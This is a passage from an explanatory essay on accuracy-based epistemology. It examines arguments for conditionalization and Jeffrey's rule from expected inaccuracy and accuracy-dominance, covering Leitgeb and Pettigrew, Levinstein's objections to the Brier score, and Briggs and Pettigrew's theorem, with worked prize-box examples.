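Your old credence in box 3 was also 1/3, yet the sum leaves out the world where the prize is in box 3, while the other two worlds keep their weights. If the sum included that world, your old credences would have the lowest expected inaccuracy. A credence of 1/3 in each box has an average Brier score of 2/3 over all three worlds. The conditionalized credences of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 average 5/6, because they score 3/2 if the prize is in box 3. Greaves and Wallace avoid this problem because they assess whole plans, and a conditionalizing plan gives box 3 a credence of 1 if the prize is there.

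Leitgeb and Pettigrew answer that learning E with certainty changes which worlds are possible for you. Once box 3 is ruled out, how accurate you would be if the prize were there no longer matters. They propose a different rule for evidence that leaves every world open but fixes some of your new credences.

Gallow raises two objections. The first is that the remaining weights add up to 2/3, so the sum is not an expectation in the usual sense, and the standard reasons for maximizing expected value do not apply to it. You could divide the weights by 2/3 without moving the minimum, but this turns them into your conditional credences. If you may already use those to assess your options, you have assumed much of what the theorem was meant to establish.

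Gallow's second objection is that "ignore worlds your evidence excludes" is a norm about evidence, and the derivation gives someone who cares only about accuracy no reason to follow it. If she calculates expected accuracy using her prior over all the worlds, she should keep her old credences. One could reply that the loss of worlds is a psychological event not open to rational criticism. Gallow thinks this would excuse far too much, such as a person who sees snow in winter and rules out every world in which climate change is real. He proposes instead that learning changes what you value.

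Leitgeb and Pettigrew accept that their theory cannot justify the constraint itself, which they call "extralogical". An argument for conditionalization can do without that justification, because the rule specifies only how to respond to E, not what entitles you to treat E as learned. But the concession does undermine the ambition to derive the rule from accuracy alone. Meacham similarly argues that you cannot derive a norm about how credences should change with evidence unless you build both time and evidence into the principle you start from.

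### Does accuracy outrank other epistemic goods?

Leitgeb and Pettigrew cannot treat accuracy as just one good among several. They say that an argument that conditionalization secures some desirable property is inconclusive if a more important goal could require you to give up that property. They make this objection to Lewis's Dutch book argument and to Marc Lange's argument from calibration. Your credences are calibrated if, for instance, one third of the propositions to which you give credence 1/3 are true. Leitgeb and Pettigrew think it would be epistemically irrational to refuse a gain in expected accuracy to stay calibrated or avoid a Dutch book.

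The boxes give some support to this ranking. If you have credence 1/3 in each box, your credences are perfectly calibrated wherever the prize is, because exactly one of the three propositions is true. After you learn that box 3 is empty, credences of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 are perfectly calibrated too. So calibration gives you no reason to prefer the second set, although its Brier score is lower, at 1/2 rather than 2/3.

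But an example in which accuracy is the better guide doesn't show that it matters more than everything else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* lists philosophers who value wisdom, understanding or a love of truth for its own sake. Proportioning your credences to your evidence is another candidate for this kind of value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who thinks accuracy is the only fundamental epistemic good must either deny that such things are virtues or explain how they derive from accuracy. Coherence is easy to derive from accuracy, because incoherent credences are dominated. Respect for evidence is harder to derive, and Gallow's second objection is a reason to doubt that it can be done.

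### A uniform prior

The second paper also contains a tentative argument for giving every open world the same credence. The diachronic norm needs old credences for its weights, but someone forming her first opinions has none. Leitgeb and Pettigrew suggest that she should minimize the plain sum of her inaccuracies over the worlds open to her. For box 1, that sum is

(1 − x)² + 2x²,

which is lowest at 1/3. Theorem 4 states the general result: your credence in A should be the proportion of open worlds in which A is true.

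This looks like an expectation calculated from a uniform prior. Leitgeb and Pettigrew deny that it presupposes one, since the believer has no credences yet, but they concede that the conclusion follows "a bit too easily". The conclusion also depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she splits the possibility that the prize is in box 1 into two worlds, one where its wrapping is red and one where it is blue, but doesn't split the possibilities for the other boxes, her credence in box 1 should be 2/4 instead of 1/3.

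Later, Pettigrew argued for a uniform prior from the rule that you should minimize your worst possible inaccuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many find this rule too cautious. Suppose a gamble pays £1,000,000 if the number of stars is odd and £1 otherwise. Someone who applied the same rule to money would turn it down for a guaranteed £2.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew do not insist on the uniform prior. They credit Dorothy Edgington with pointing out that you might want a different prior so that you can learn from experience. Suppose you are about to see ten tosses of a coin of unknown bias, and you give the same credence to each of the 1,024 possible sequences. After nine heads, two sequences remain, one ending in heads and the other in tails, and conditionalization leaves your credence in a tenth head at 1/2.

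## Uncertain evidence and the case against the Brier score

The derivation of conditionalization covers evidence that rules out worlds, but experience often changes your credences without ruling any out. Levinstein, in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, imagines a piece of paper in a dark room. Your credence that it is red is 0.3, then a little light comes in under the door and your credence rises to 0.7. You have not become certain of anything about the colour, so you have no proposition E to conditionalize on, but your other credences may still need to change.

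Richard Jeffrey proposed the standard rule for such cases in 1965. Leitgeb and Pettigrew found that their accuracy norm, combined with squared distance, requires a different rule. In 2012 Levinstein argued that their rule is so bad that we should stop measuring inaccuracy by the Brier score.

### Jeffrey's rule

Suppose the propositions E₁, ..., Eₘ form a partition, and call each of them a cell. Your experience sets your new credence in each cell Eᵢ to some number qᵢ, without ruling out any worlds. Jeffrey's rule says that your new credence in any proposition A should be

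Σ qᵢ × c(A | Eᵢ),

where c is your prior and gives every cell a credence above 0. If you think that half of the red sheets in the house are lined but only a tenth of the others, your credence that the paper is lined should rise from 0.22 to 0.38. When one of the numbers qᵢ is 1 and the rest are 0, the formula becomes ordinary conditionalization.

The rule depends on rigidity, the condition that for every A and every cell Eᵢ, your credence in A given Eᵢ does not change in the update. By the probability axioms, your new credence in A must be the sum of your new credences in the cells, each multiplied by your new credence in A given that cell. If the conditional credences have not changed, this sum is Jeffrey's formula. Leitgeb and Pettigrew credit Carl Wagner with pointing out that Jeffrey himself included rigidity among the constraints that experience imposes.

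Rigidity seems right for the paper, because seeing it in that light gives you evidence only about its colour. It fails when an experience also bears on what is true within a cell, as when you hear the rattle from box 1 while seeing that box 3 is empty.

### Adding where Jeffrey multiplies

Leitgeb and Pettigrew compare the two rules using a person seen in the distance. The person is Paul (a man with blond hair), Jeff (a man with black hair) or Taj (a woman with black hair), and your credences are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A further look rules nobody out but lowers your credence that the person is male from 5/6 to 1/2. Under the norm, you must adopt the probability function that has the lowest expected inaccuracy among those that meet this constraint, calculated from your prior over all three worlds.

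| New credences | Paul | Jeff | Taj | Expected inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule | 1/5 | 3/10 | 1/2 | 0.780 |
| Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.778 |

(The paper prints 35/54, or about 0.648, for the second figure, but the sum comes to 7/9. The ranking is the same either way.)

Jeffrey's rule multiplies your credences in the two men by 3/5 and your credence in Taj by 3. The other rule subtracts 1/6 from each man and adds 1/3 to Taj. To see where it comes from, write n for the new credences and treat n and c as points whose coordinates are the credences in the individual worlds. With squared distance,

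Σ c(w) ‖w − n‖² = ‖n − c‖² + (1 − ‖c‖²).

The last term doesn't depend on n, so the best new credences are those closest to the old ones. You have to lower your credences for Paul and Jeff by a total of 1/3. If you lower Paul's by a and Jeff's by b, you add a² + b² to the squared distance. Since a + b is fixed, this sum is smallest when a and b are equal.

In general, you add the same amount to your credence in every world in a cell, namely (qᵢ − c(Eᵢ)) divided by the number of worlds in the cell. If this would make a credence negative, you set it to 0 and spread the rest of the change evenly over the other worlds in the cell. In one of Levinstein's examples, the prior credences in three worlds are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the first must rise to 0.8. The other two worlds must share 0.2, and the additive rule gives them 0 and 0.2. Jeffrey's rule gives them about 0.06 and 0.14.

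Leitgeb and Pettigrew apply the norm to the whole credence function here because the version that assesses each proposition separately can't always be satisfied. That version would have you leave unchanged every credence that the experience doesn't fix, since this maximizes expected accuracy by your prior. You would keep 1/3 in Paul and 1/2 in Jeff while giving 1/2 to "Paul or Jeff", which violates the probability axioms.

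They count it as an advantage of the additive rule that it can raise a credence from 0, which Jeffrey's rule can never do. You could therefore come to take seriously something you were once certain was false.

Under both rules, the order of experiences can affect your final credences. Suppose another look sets your credence in black hair to 3/4. Under the additive rule, your final credence in Paul is 1/4 if this look comes second, but 5/48 if it comes first. Some critics considered the same feature fatal to Jeffrey's rule. Leitgeb and Pettigrew borrow a reply from Marc Lange: two experiences that bring you to 3/4 from different sets of credences may be different experiences. This is a fair answer, and even if it failed, the problem would not favour either rule.

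### Ghosts and unemployment

Levinstein finds a more serious problem. In his example, you are almost sure that the car behind a door is blue rather than red. You also think there is a tiny chance that ghosts exist, and you regard the two questions as independent. The door opens in fairly good light, and your credence that the car is red jumps to 0.99.

| | Blue, ghosts | Blue, no ghosts | Red, ghosts | Red, no ghosts |
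|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.000476 | 0.95 | 0.000025 | 0.0495 |
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.000005 | 0.009995 | 0.000495 | 0.989505 |
| Additive rule | 0 | 0.01 | 0.470 | 0.520 |

Jeffrey's rule leaves your credence in ghosts at 0.0005, but the additive rule raises it to 0.47. The additive rule splits about 0.94 evenly between the two red worlds, although you had considered one about 2,000 times as probable as the other.

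In his other case, you think the president has a 43 percent chance of re-election, but only a 25 percent chance if unemployment rises. Then your credence that unemployment will rise goes from 0.2 to 0.98. The additive rule raises your credence in re-election slightly, to 0.44, while Jeffrey's rule lowers it to about 0.25.

The results also depend on how finely you divide the possibilities. In a variant from Gallow, you are 5 percent confident that ghosts exist and 40 percent confident that a prize is behind the right-hand door. When you become certain that the prize is there, the additive rule raises your credence in ghosts to 32 percent, or to 42 percent if you distinguish two equally likely ways for ghosts to exist. Lukits (2021), in *Symmetry and partial belief geometry*, makes the same objection using a detective who divides the hypothesis that a suspect is guilty according to whether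 the pound has fallen against gold. The pound's value should have no bearing on who committed the crime.

Minimizing expected inaccuracy leads to a high credence in ghosts because the expectation still gives a weight of 0.95 to the world where the car is blue and there are no ghosts. In that world, the additive rule's credences have a Brier score of about 1.47 and Jeffrey's about 1.96, because squaring penalizes one large error more than two errors half the size. If the car is red and there are no ghosts, the additive rule scores about 0.45 and Jeffrey's rule almost 0. The additive rule therefore hedges against the car being blue by giving up accuracy in the world where it is red and there are no ghosts, which makes sense only if you ignore what you have just seen.

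### Near certainty and certainty

The additive rule does not approach conditionalization as the evidence approaches certainty. The original three-box example hides this, because with equal credences in boxes 1 and 2 both rules keep them equal. Suppose instead that your priors match the lottery chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, and that a glimpse of box 3 in poor light lowers your credence in it to q. Your new credence in box 1 should then be

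(3/4) × (1 − q) by Jeffrey's rule, and 2/3 − q/2 by the additive rule.

As q approaches 0, the first approaches 3/4 and the second approaches 2/3. Conditionalization requires 3/4 once you are certain that box 3 is empty.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew accept this result. On their view, only learning for certain that box 3 is empty removes the box 3 world from the sum. If you lower your credence in box 3, that world still counts at its old weight, even if the new credence is 0. Levinstein points out that a credence of 0 would then represent two attitudes, one that excludes a possibility for good and one that keeps it open with the lowest possible confidence. He finds this troubling but perhaps not fatal.

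The car example makes the distinction harder to accept. If your credence that the car is red is 0.99, your credence in ghosts should be 0.47, and at 0.9999 it should be slightly higher. But if you learn for certain that the car is red, your credence in ghosts should return to 0.0005.

### Would a logarithmic measure help?

Levinstein recommends replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, −ln c(w). In the three-person case, a new credence of x in Paul leaves 1/2 − x for Jeff, so the part of the expected score that you can change is

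−(1/3) ln x − (1/2) ln(1/2 − x).

This is lowest when the ratio of x to 1/2 − x is 2 to 3, the same as the ratio of the old credences. So x is 1/5, the value Jeffrey's rule gives. The same calculation works for any two worlds in the same cell, so the logarithmic score always preserves the ratio of the credences in them.

*In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon 2019) gives an independent reason to like this score by showing that it is the only proper measure that depends just on the probability given to the true member of a partition. But the score is perfect for someone with credence 1 in every world, so it can't support the dominance argument for probabilism. Gallow makes this point against Levinstein. If the norm lets you choose from all credence functions, conditionalization doesn't minimize expected inaccuracy, because certainty in every surviving world does better.

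Pettigrew (2020), in *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy*, concedes the problem with the Brier score and looks for a measure that supports both norms. His "enhanced log score" gives a credence of x a penalty of −ln x + x if the proposition is true and x if it is false. When you have credence p, the expected penalty is x − p ln x, which is smallest at x = p, so the score is strictly proper. Added up over the individual worlds, the penalties come to

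−ln c(w) + (the sum of your credences in all the worlds).

For probability functions the second term is always 1, so the measure ranks them exactly as the logarithmic score does and leads to Jeffrey's rule. If someone is certain of every world, the second term equals the number of worlds, so she no longer gets a perfect score. Pettigrew proved that, apart from trivial rescalings, no other strictly proper score for individual credences has this combination of features.

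A week later, in *Update on updating* (2020), he withdrew his recommendation. Catrin Campbell-Moore had asked what happens if the measure covers every proposition, including "box 1 or box 3", not just individual worlds. With three worlds, every strictly proper way of scoring single credences then gives the same result, which is not conditionalization.

The lottery priors show why. If you must give box 3 a credence of 0, your credences in "box 1" and "box 1 or box 3" must both be the same number, x. Your priors for them were 1/2 and 5/6. Scoring x once against each of these probabilities is the same as scoring it twice against their average, so by strict propriety the best value is that average, 2/3. The corresponding propositions about box 2 lead to the same answer, as did the additive rule.

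This doesn't contradict Levinstein's result, because his score depends only on the credence in the actual world. But if you score all your credences separately, and treat certainty merely as a constraint on the new ones, replacing the Brier score with another strictly proper score won't recover conditionalization.

### Adding rigidity, or using two measures

A defender of the Brier score could require the new credences to satisfy rigidity. Jeffrey's rule follows immediately, because rigidity and the new credences in the cells determine all the other credences. Leitgeb and Pettigrew allow this. They see the two rules as solutions to the same problem under different constraints, and their theory justifies neither set of constraints.

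Levinstein calls the added requirement ad hoc, arguing that if accuracy is your goal, you should not give up expected accuracy just to keep certain ratios fixed. This is a strong objection to anyone who wants to derive every norm from accuracy, but a weaker one to someone who thinks that the light under the door is evidence only about the colour and that your new credences should respect this.

However, rigidity can't be a universal requirement. Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that a non-rigid update is better when learning that something is true also changes your view of what makes it true. This exception doesn't support the additive rule, because seeing a red car gives you no new information about ghosts.

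Another option is to use different accuracy measures for different purposes. *In Good Form* (Wroński 2018) defends the Brier score in arguments about your credences at a single time, but favours inverse relative entropy for updating. Minimizing it amounts to minimizing the expected logarithmic score. Levinstein had already called such a division ad hoc at best, since it implies that you want a different kind of accuracy for your future beliefs than for your present ones. Wroński's position is consistent, but accepting it means giving up on deriving both norms from one conception of accuracy.

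### Should an outdated prior choose the posterior?

Perhaps the mistake is to use your prior to decide what to believe now. Once you have seen the car, your old credence of 0.95 in "blue, no ghosts" is out of date, and you might rely on your total evidence instead.

Levinstein tries to show that the Brier score has a problem even then. Alice has the prior from the car case, Leopold has the credences given by the additive rule, and Jeff has those given by Jeffrey's rule. By the Brier score, Alice expects Leopold to be more accurate than Jeff. If she had no new evidence and a scientist forced her to take a pill that would give her one man's credences or the other's, she would choose Leopold's. But if she saw the car and became 0.99 confident that it was red, she would adopt Jeff's. Levinstein adds that a good policy for responding to evidence should also produce priors that rank other credences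 well. If Alice keeps giving high rankings to credences that she will later reject, he thinks, either the rankings or the later credences could be improved.

He calls this argument rough-and-ready, and it doesn't seem to succeed. Alice prefers Leopold's credences because they do less badly if the car is blue, and before the door opens she is right to think that it probably is. After she has seen the car, how the credences do if it is blue should carry almost no weight, so the change in her evidence explains why her two choices differ.

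The expected-accuracy argument would then need weights that take the experience into account. Gallow's proposal for evidence learned with certainty is that you stop caring how accurate your credences are in the worlds it excludes. Park (2025), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization and Value Changes*, extends this to uncertain evidence by multiplying the value of accuracy in each cell by a positive factor λᵢ. If I is your original inaccuracy measure, the quantity to minimize is, in effect,

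Σᵢ λᵢ Σ c(w) I(n, w),

where the inner sum covers the worlds in Eᵢ. In the three-person case, factors of 3/5 for the men and 3 for Taj turn the weights into 1/5, 3/10 and 1/2. These are a probability function, so every strictly proper measure says that you should adopt them, and they are the credences that Jeffrey's rule recommends.

Park considers the worry that if you keep the same factors after updating, you should update again, to 1/15, 1/10 and 5/6, and so on until you are nearly certain that the person is Taj. He replies that you should return to the original measure once your credences reflect the experience, because otherwise you count the experience twice. That is reasonable, but he still assumes much of what the argument is meant to establish. He applies one factor to all the worlds in a cell, which is what preserves their ratios, and he doesn't explain why the experience should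 change the value of accuracy in that way. Park admits that orthodox Bayesians may find this unsatisfactory.

The argument still holds for evidence learned with certainty if the excluded worlds drop out of the calculation. Gallow's proof shows that every strictly proper measure, including the Brier score, then favours conditionalization. With the lottery priors, the sum for box 1 is (1/2)(1 − x)² + (1/6)x², which is lowest at x = 3/4. Greaves and Wallace's theorem, which compares whole plans, gives the same credence without dropping any worlds.

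## Briggs and Pettigrew's dominance argument

The arguments from expected accuracy all rely on your prior, either to choose a plan before the evidence arrives or to choose new credences afterwards. Pettigrew and Briggs wanted an argument that doesn't rely on the prior in this way, partly because they hoped to show that failing to conditionalize is a form of inconsistency, as Lewis and others had described it. They count attitudes as inconsistent only if those attitudes guarantee a failure however things turn out. On their view, a high expected inaccuracy shows only that a plan is foolhardy.

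Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain are dominated, because some other pair of credences is more accurate whether or not it rains. Briggs and Pettigrew looked for the same fault in people who don't plan to conditionalize. The rule against dominated options is less controversial among decision theorists than the rule of minimizing expected inaccuracy.

### An earlier attempt by way of reflection

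In *A non-pragmatic dominance argument for conditionalization*, Williams (2013) treats inaccuracy as distance from an ideal. If you knew which world was actual, your ideal credences would be 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. Williams calls these "godlike". He calls the ideal credences for partial information, such as knowing only that box 3 is empty, "angelic"; they are less extreme. He applies dominance to both. On his principle, your credences are flawed if, for some partition of the worlds your evidence leaves open, a single alternative is closer than yours to the angelic credences for every member of the partition.

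You avoid this flaw only if your credences are a weighted average of the angelic ones, by the same geometry as in the argument for probabilism. Williams also assumes that a good updating rule takes you from flawless credences to the angelic credences for whatever you learn. Your present credences must then be a weighted average of the credences you would adopt on learning each member of the partition. This is van Fraassen's principle of general reflection, which he had shown leads to conditionalization if you always become certain of what you learn.

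To see why, write the average as c = Σ λ_E a_E. Each a_E gives credence 1 to E and 0 to the other members of the partition, so the weight λ_E must be c(E). For any proposition A, only a_E gives "A and E" any credence, so

c(A and E) = c(E) × a_E(A),

which is the equation that defines a conditionalizing plan.

Under the rival plan, your credences in boxes 1, 2 and 3 will end up as either (3/4, 1/4, 0) or (0, 0, 1). Any weighted average of these that gives box 1 some credence gives it three times as much as box 2, so your prior of 1/3 in each box is not a weighted average of them. Credences of (0.46, 0.15, 0.39), for instance, are closer to both than your prior is.

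However, those credences are further from the truth than your prior if the prize is in box 2. Williams's principle thus requires closeness to better-informed opinion as well as closeness to the truth. He sees no reason why needless distance from an ideal should matter when the ideal is godlike but not when it is angelic. But someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to treat the two differently, because only the godlike credences match the truth. Williams also admits that what counts as ideal may depend on your "stance", which includes your attitude to epistemic risk and your deepest prejudices, and that his argument does not apply if the news changes your stance.

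### Why a plan cannot be judged alone

Briggs and Pettigrew measure accuracy only against the truth. They can't argue against the rival plan simply by finding another plan that is more accurate wherever the prize is, because no such plan exists. The rival plan updates a prior of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 by conditionalization, so by Greaves and Wallace's theorem it has a lower expected inaccuracy, calculated from that prior, than any other plan. The prior gives every world some credence, so a plan that even weakly dominated the rival plan would have a still lower expected inaccuracy, which is impossible.

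The same reasoning protects any plan whose credences obey the probability axioms and give zero credence to worlds that the evidence excludes. Such a plan fits any prior formed by taking a weighted average of the planned credences, with a positive weight for each piece of evidence and weights that add up to 1. Conditionalizing this prior on any piece of evidence gives back the credences planned for that evidence.

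Your prior is not at fault by itself either, since it obeys the axioms. Any fault that a dominance argument can reveal must lie in the combination of prior and plan, so Briggs and Pettigrew evaluate the two together, in Pettigrew's phrase "from no particular point of view". Lewis's Dutch book argument also evaluates the combination, but by the bets it leads you to accept, while Briggs and Pettigrew score the combination itself for accuracy.

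### Adding the two scores

Your plan already has an inaccuracy at each world, namely that of the credences it would give you there. To extend the measure to strategies, Pettigrew and Briggs assume temporal separability:

I(⟨c, a⟩, w) = I(c, w) + I(a_E, w),

where ⟨c, a⟩ is the strategy with prior c and plan a, and E is the evidence you would receive at w. The name is slightly misleading, as Rooyakkers (2024) points out in *All About Actual Accuracy-Dominance*, because you have the prior and the plan at the same time. Whether it makes sense to add these scores is a separate question from what follows if you do.

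The table gives the totals for four strategies, using the Brier score summed over the three propositions that each place the prize in a single box. All four plans make you certain of box 3 if you learn that the prize is there.

| Prior credences in boxes 1, 2 and 3 | Planned credence in box 1 if box 3 is empty | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 | Prize in box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3/4 | 0.792 | 1.792 | 0.667 |
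| 0.42, 0.22, 0.36 | 0.656 | 0.751 | 1.776 | 0.634 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.167 | 1.167 | 0.667 |
| 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 3/4 | 0.514 | 2.181 | 0.722 |

The top row shows your strategy. If the prize is in box 1, your prior contributes 0.667 to the total inaccuracy and your planned credences contribute 0.125. The strategy in the row below conditionalizes, since 0.42 divided by 0.64 is about 0.656. It strongly dominates yours, because it is less inaccurate wherever the prize is.

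Keeping your prior and conditionalizing on it doesn't dominate your strategy, because the total would be much worse if the prize is in box 1. Keeping your plan and switching to the prior that fits it doesn't either. In general, you can't dominate this strategy by changing only the prior or only the plan, because the new part would have to dominate the one it replaced, which is impossible in both cases.

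Changing both parts works because the losses from one change can be smaller than the gains from the other:

| Change in inaccuracy | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 | Prize in box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the new prior | −0.152 | +0.248 | −0.032 |
| From the new plan | +0.111 | −0.264 | 0 |
| Total | −0.041 | −0.016 | −0.032 |

You can see where the gain comes from by making small changes to your prior and your plan. Suppose you move a small amount t of credence from box 2 to box 1 in your prior. Your Brier score falls by about 2t if the prize is in box 1 and rises by about 2t if it is in box 2. If you also lower your planned credence in box 1 by t, your score rises by about t if the prize is in box 1 and falls by about 3t if it is in box 2. Together, the two changes reduce your inaccuracy by about t in either case. They make almost no difference if the prize is in box 3, but a further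 small shift of prior credence towards box 3 reduces your inaccuracy there too.

The rates of exchange are one to one for the prior and three to one for the plan, which are the odds each assigns to box 1 against box 2. If the odds were the same, as they are when you conditionalize, you could not gain in both worlds by trading accuracy in one for accuracy in the other. Lewis's bookmaker profited from the same mismatch by buying a bet on box 1 at one price and selling it back at another.

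This also explains why the two scores need not count equally. Pettigrew and Briggs allow any positive weights α and β, so that the inaccuracy of the strategy is

α I(c, w) + β I(a_E, w).

You might make β smaller than α if you cared less about your future accuracy. The weights change how far you must adjust each part, but they don't affect the odds, so a dominating strategy still exists, though it may not be the one in the table. If β were half of α, for example, the strategy in the table would do worse than yours if the prize were in box 2.

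### The theorem and the norm

For the general result, Pettigrew and Briggs assume temporal separability together with the four usual conditions on an inaccuracy measure: additivity, continuity, extensionality and strict propriety. They call a strategy probabilistic if its prior and all its planned credences obey the probability axioms. Their theorem makes three claims:

- For every strategy that is not probabilistic, there is a probabilistic and conditionalizing strategy that weakly dominates it.
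- For every strategy that does not conditionalize, there is a probabilistic and conditionalizing strategy that strongly dominates it.
- If a strategy is both probabilistic and conditionalizing, no strategy even weakly dominates it.

Nielsen later found exceptions to the last claim, but only where some possible evidence has prior credence 0.

If all the evidence and every world have positive prior credence, you can prove that last claim by calculating expected inaccuracy from the strategy's own prior. Strict propriety implies that the prior has lower expected inaccuracy than any other credence function, and Greaves and Wallace's theorem implies that the conditionalizing plan has lower expected inaccuracy than any other plan. The strategy that combines them therefore has the lowest expected total. No strategy weakly dominates it, because one that did would have a lower expected total. The proof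 uses expected inaccuracy, but the argument doesn't assume that anyone ought to minimize it.

To get from the theorem to a claim about rationality, Briggs and Pettigrew apply to strategies the same cautious principle that supports probabilism. It is irrational to adopt a strategy if some alternative strongly dominates it and nothing even weakly dominates that alternative. The strategy with the prior of 0.42, 0.22 and 0.36 strongly dominates yours, and nothing weakly dominates it because it gives positive credence to every world. The principle therefore rules out combining a prior of 1/3 in each box with the rival plan.

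### The geometry behind the theorem

The proof extends the geometrical argument for probabilism, in which credences obey the axioms exactly when their point is a weighted average of the worlds' points. Briggs and Pettigrew represent a strategy as a single point by listing the prior credences, followed by the credences planned for each piece of evidence. The box example needs only nine numbers if we again include only the propositions that name a single box.

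Accuracy at a world depends on two parts of this list, the prior and the credences planned for the evidence that arrives there. The point for a world is your list with those two parts replaced by the truth values at that world and the rest unchanged.

| | Prior | Planned for "box 1 or box 2" | Planned for "box 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your strategy | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3/4, 1/4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Point for box 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
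| Point for box 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Point for box 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 3/4, 1/4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The squared distance from your strategy to the point for a world is your strategy's total Brier score in that world. The unchanged parts are the same in both lists, so they add nothing to the distance.

The central lemma is that a probabilistic strategy conditionalizes exactly when its point is a weighted average of the points constructed from it in this way. The prior part of the list determines the weights, because a weighted average of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) equals your prior only if the weight on each world is your prior credence in that world.

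Now consider the part planned for evidence E. In the worlds where E is true, which have a combined weight of c(E), this part consists of truth values. In the other worlds, it consists of the credences you planned. The average for a proposition A is therefore

c(A and E) + (1 − c(E)) × a_E(A).

If your strategy is the average of these points, this must equal a_E(A). Subtract (1 − c(E)) × a_E(A) from both sides, and you are left with

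c(A and E) = c(E) × a_E(A),

so the plan conditionalizes. The steps also work in reverse. For the rival plan, the average for box 1 is 1/3 + 1/3 × 3/4, or 7/12, which doesn't match the planned 3/4. With a planned credence of 1/2, the average is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, which is 1/2, as it should be.

Your strategy therefore lies outside the region that the averages fill, and the nearest point in the region is closer to every world's point than your strategy is. Here the nearest point is a strategy with a prior of 0.40, 0.24 and 0.36 and a planned credence of 0.67 in box 1 if box 3 is empty. It scores 0.765, 1.765 and 0.627 in the three worlds, so it dominates yours. For measures other than the Brier score, Briggs and Pettigrew use the generalised distances from the proof for probabilism and add them up over the parts of the list.

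Briggs and Pettigrew treat the distance from the new strategy to each point as the new strategy's inaccuracy, which is not quite correct. The points still contain parts of your old plan, and the new plan may differ from it. For example, if the prize is in box 3, the squared distance is 0.640 but the new strategy's inaccuracy is only 0.627. Pettigrew later stated correctly that the distance is at least as great as the inaccuracy. The mistake does not undermine the argument because, given this relation, a strategy that is closer to every point must still be more accurate in every world.

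A larger gap in the argument is that the new strategy dominates yours but doesn't conditionalize, since 0.40 divided by 0.64 is 0.625 and the planned credence is 0.67. The new strategy is an average of points constructed from your old strategy, but the lemma requires points constructed from the new one. If you repeat the procedure starting from the new strategy, the planned credence is about 0.656 and the conditional credence is about 0.648. The difference between the two therefore falls from 0.25 for your strategy to 0.045 and then to 0.008.

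Pettigrew and Briggs complete the proof with a transfinite sequence of strategies, each dominating the ones before it, that continues until no further improvement is possible. A simpler argument gives the same result. Continuity guarantees that, among the strategies at least as accurate as the first improvement in every world, some strategy has the lowest sum of inaccuracies over the worlds. No strategy even weakly dominates it, because a strategy that did would have a lower sum. It must therefore be probabilistic and conditionalizing, since every strategy that is not is dominated by another. It also strongly dominates the original strategy.

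### Plans that permit more than one response

The theorem covers only plans that fix a single response to each piece of evidence. Suppose your prior is still 1/3 in each box, but if box 3 is empty, your plan permits either credence 3/4 in box 1 and 1/4 in box 2 or the reverse. Whether anything dominates this strategy depends on how you score a plan that leaves the choice open.

Pettigrew considers two methods of scoring. One is to average the inaccuracies of the permitted responses. If the prize is in box 1, the average is (0.125 + 1.125)/2, or 0.625, and it is the same for box 2. A plan to adopt 1/2 scores 0.5 in either case, and if you also shift a little prior credence towards box 3, you become more accurate in every world. Pettigrew proves that, with this method, every strategy that doesn't conditionalize has an alternative that dominates it.

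Alternatively, you can treat each response as a separate possibility. If the prize is in box 1 and you respond with 3/4, your planned credences score 0.125. Nothing dominates your strategy when the possibilities are divided this way. Some strategies are undominated even though the prior is not a weighted average of the permitted responses. Those strategies are vulnerable to a Dutch book, so with this method the accuracy argument is weaker than the betting argument.

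Averaging seems reasonable, but Pettigrew notes that a defender of conditionalization must show that averaging is required, and he doesn't see how to do that. Without such an argument, the dominance theorem gives a person no reason to choose a single response in advance. The theorem counts against the rival plan because that plan specifies a single response in advance.

### The combination is at fault

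Pettigrew and Briggs derive a wide-scope norm. If you know that you will learn which member of a partition is true, and nothing more, you should have a prior and a plan such that the plan conditionalizes on the prior. In the published abstract, they write that plans which conflict with conditionalization "give rise to inconsistent attitudes". For a plan like the rival one, the inconsistency arises only when you combine it with a prior that it does not conditionalize on.

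The dominance argument shows that you have to change your plan, your prior or both, but you need a judgement about your prior to decide which. The strategy that dominates yours may not be the one you would choose. Given a prior of 1/3 in each box, the expected total inaccuracy is 1.083 for your present strategy, 1.054 for the dominating one, and 1.000 for keeping the prior and conditionalizing on it. So if you trust your prior, you should keep it and change the plan. If you think instead that 3/4 is the right response to the news, and so trust the prior that fits it, you will expect to do best by keeping the plan and changing your prior.

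Briggs and Pettigrew use a practical case to explain why a combination can be faulty even if neither part is. You buy cinema tickets in the morning, then change your mind in the afternoon and sell them to a friend for slightly less. You would have had more money if you had done neither, so another pair of actions dominates yours. But it doesn't follow that, having bought the tickets, you were irrational to sell them. Likewise, the dominance argument does not show that someone with a particular prior must update by conditionalizing on it. Applying even the wide-scope norm to actual changes of credence takes a further step.

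Following Susan Vineberg, they also allow that it may sometimes be rational to remain inconsistent. Suppose you know that the lottery gave boxes 1, 2 and 3 chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, but you can't rid yourself of a credence of 1/3 in each. You can still control how you plan to update. If you plan to have credence 1/2 in box 1 when box 3 is empty, you will be consistent, but your plan will ignore what you know about the lottery. If you plan on 3/4, your response will fit the evidence, but another strategy will dominate yours.

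## Nielsen's counterexample and corrected theorems

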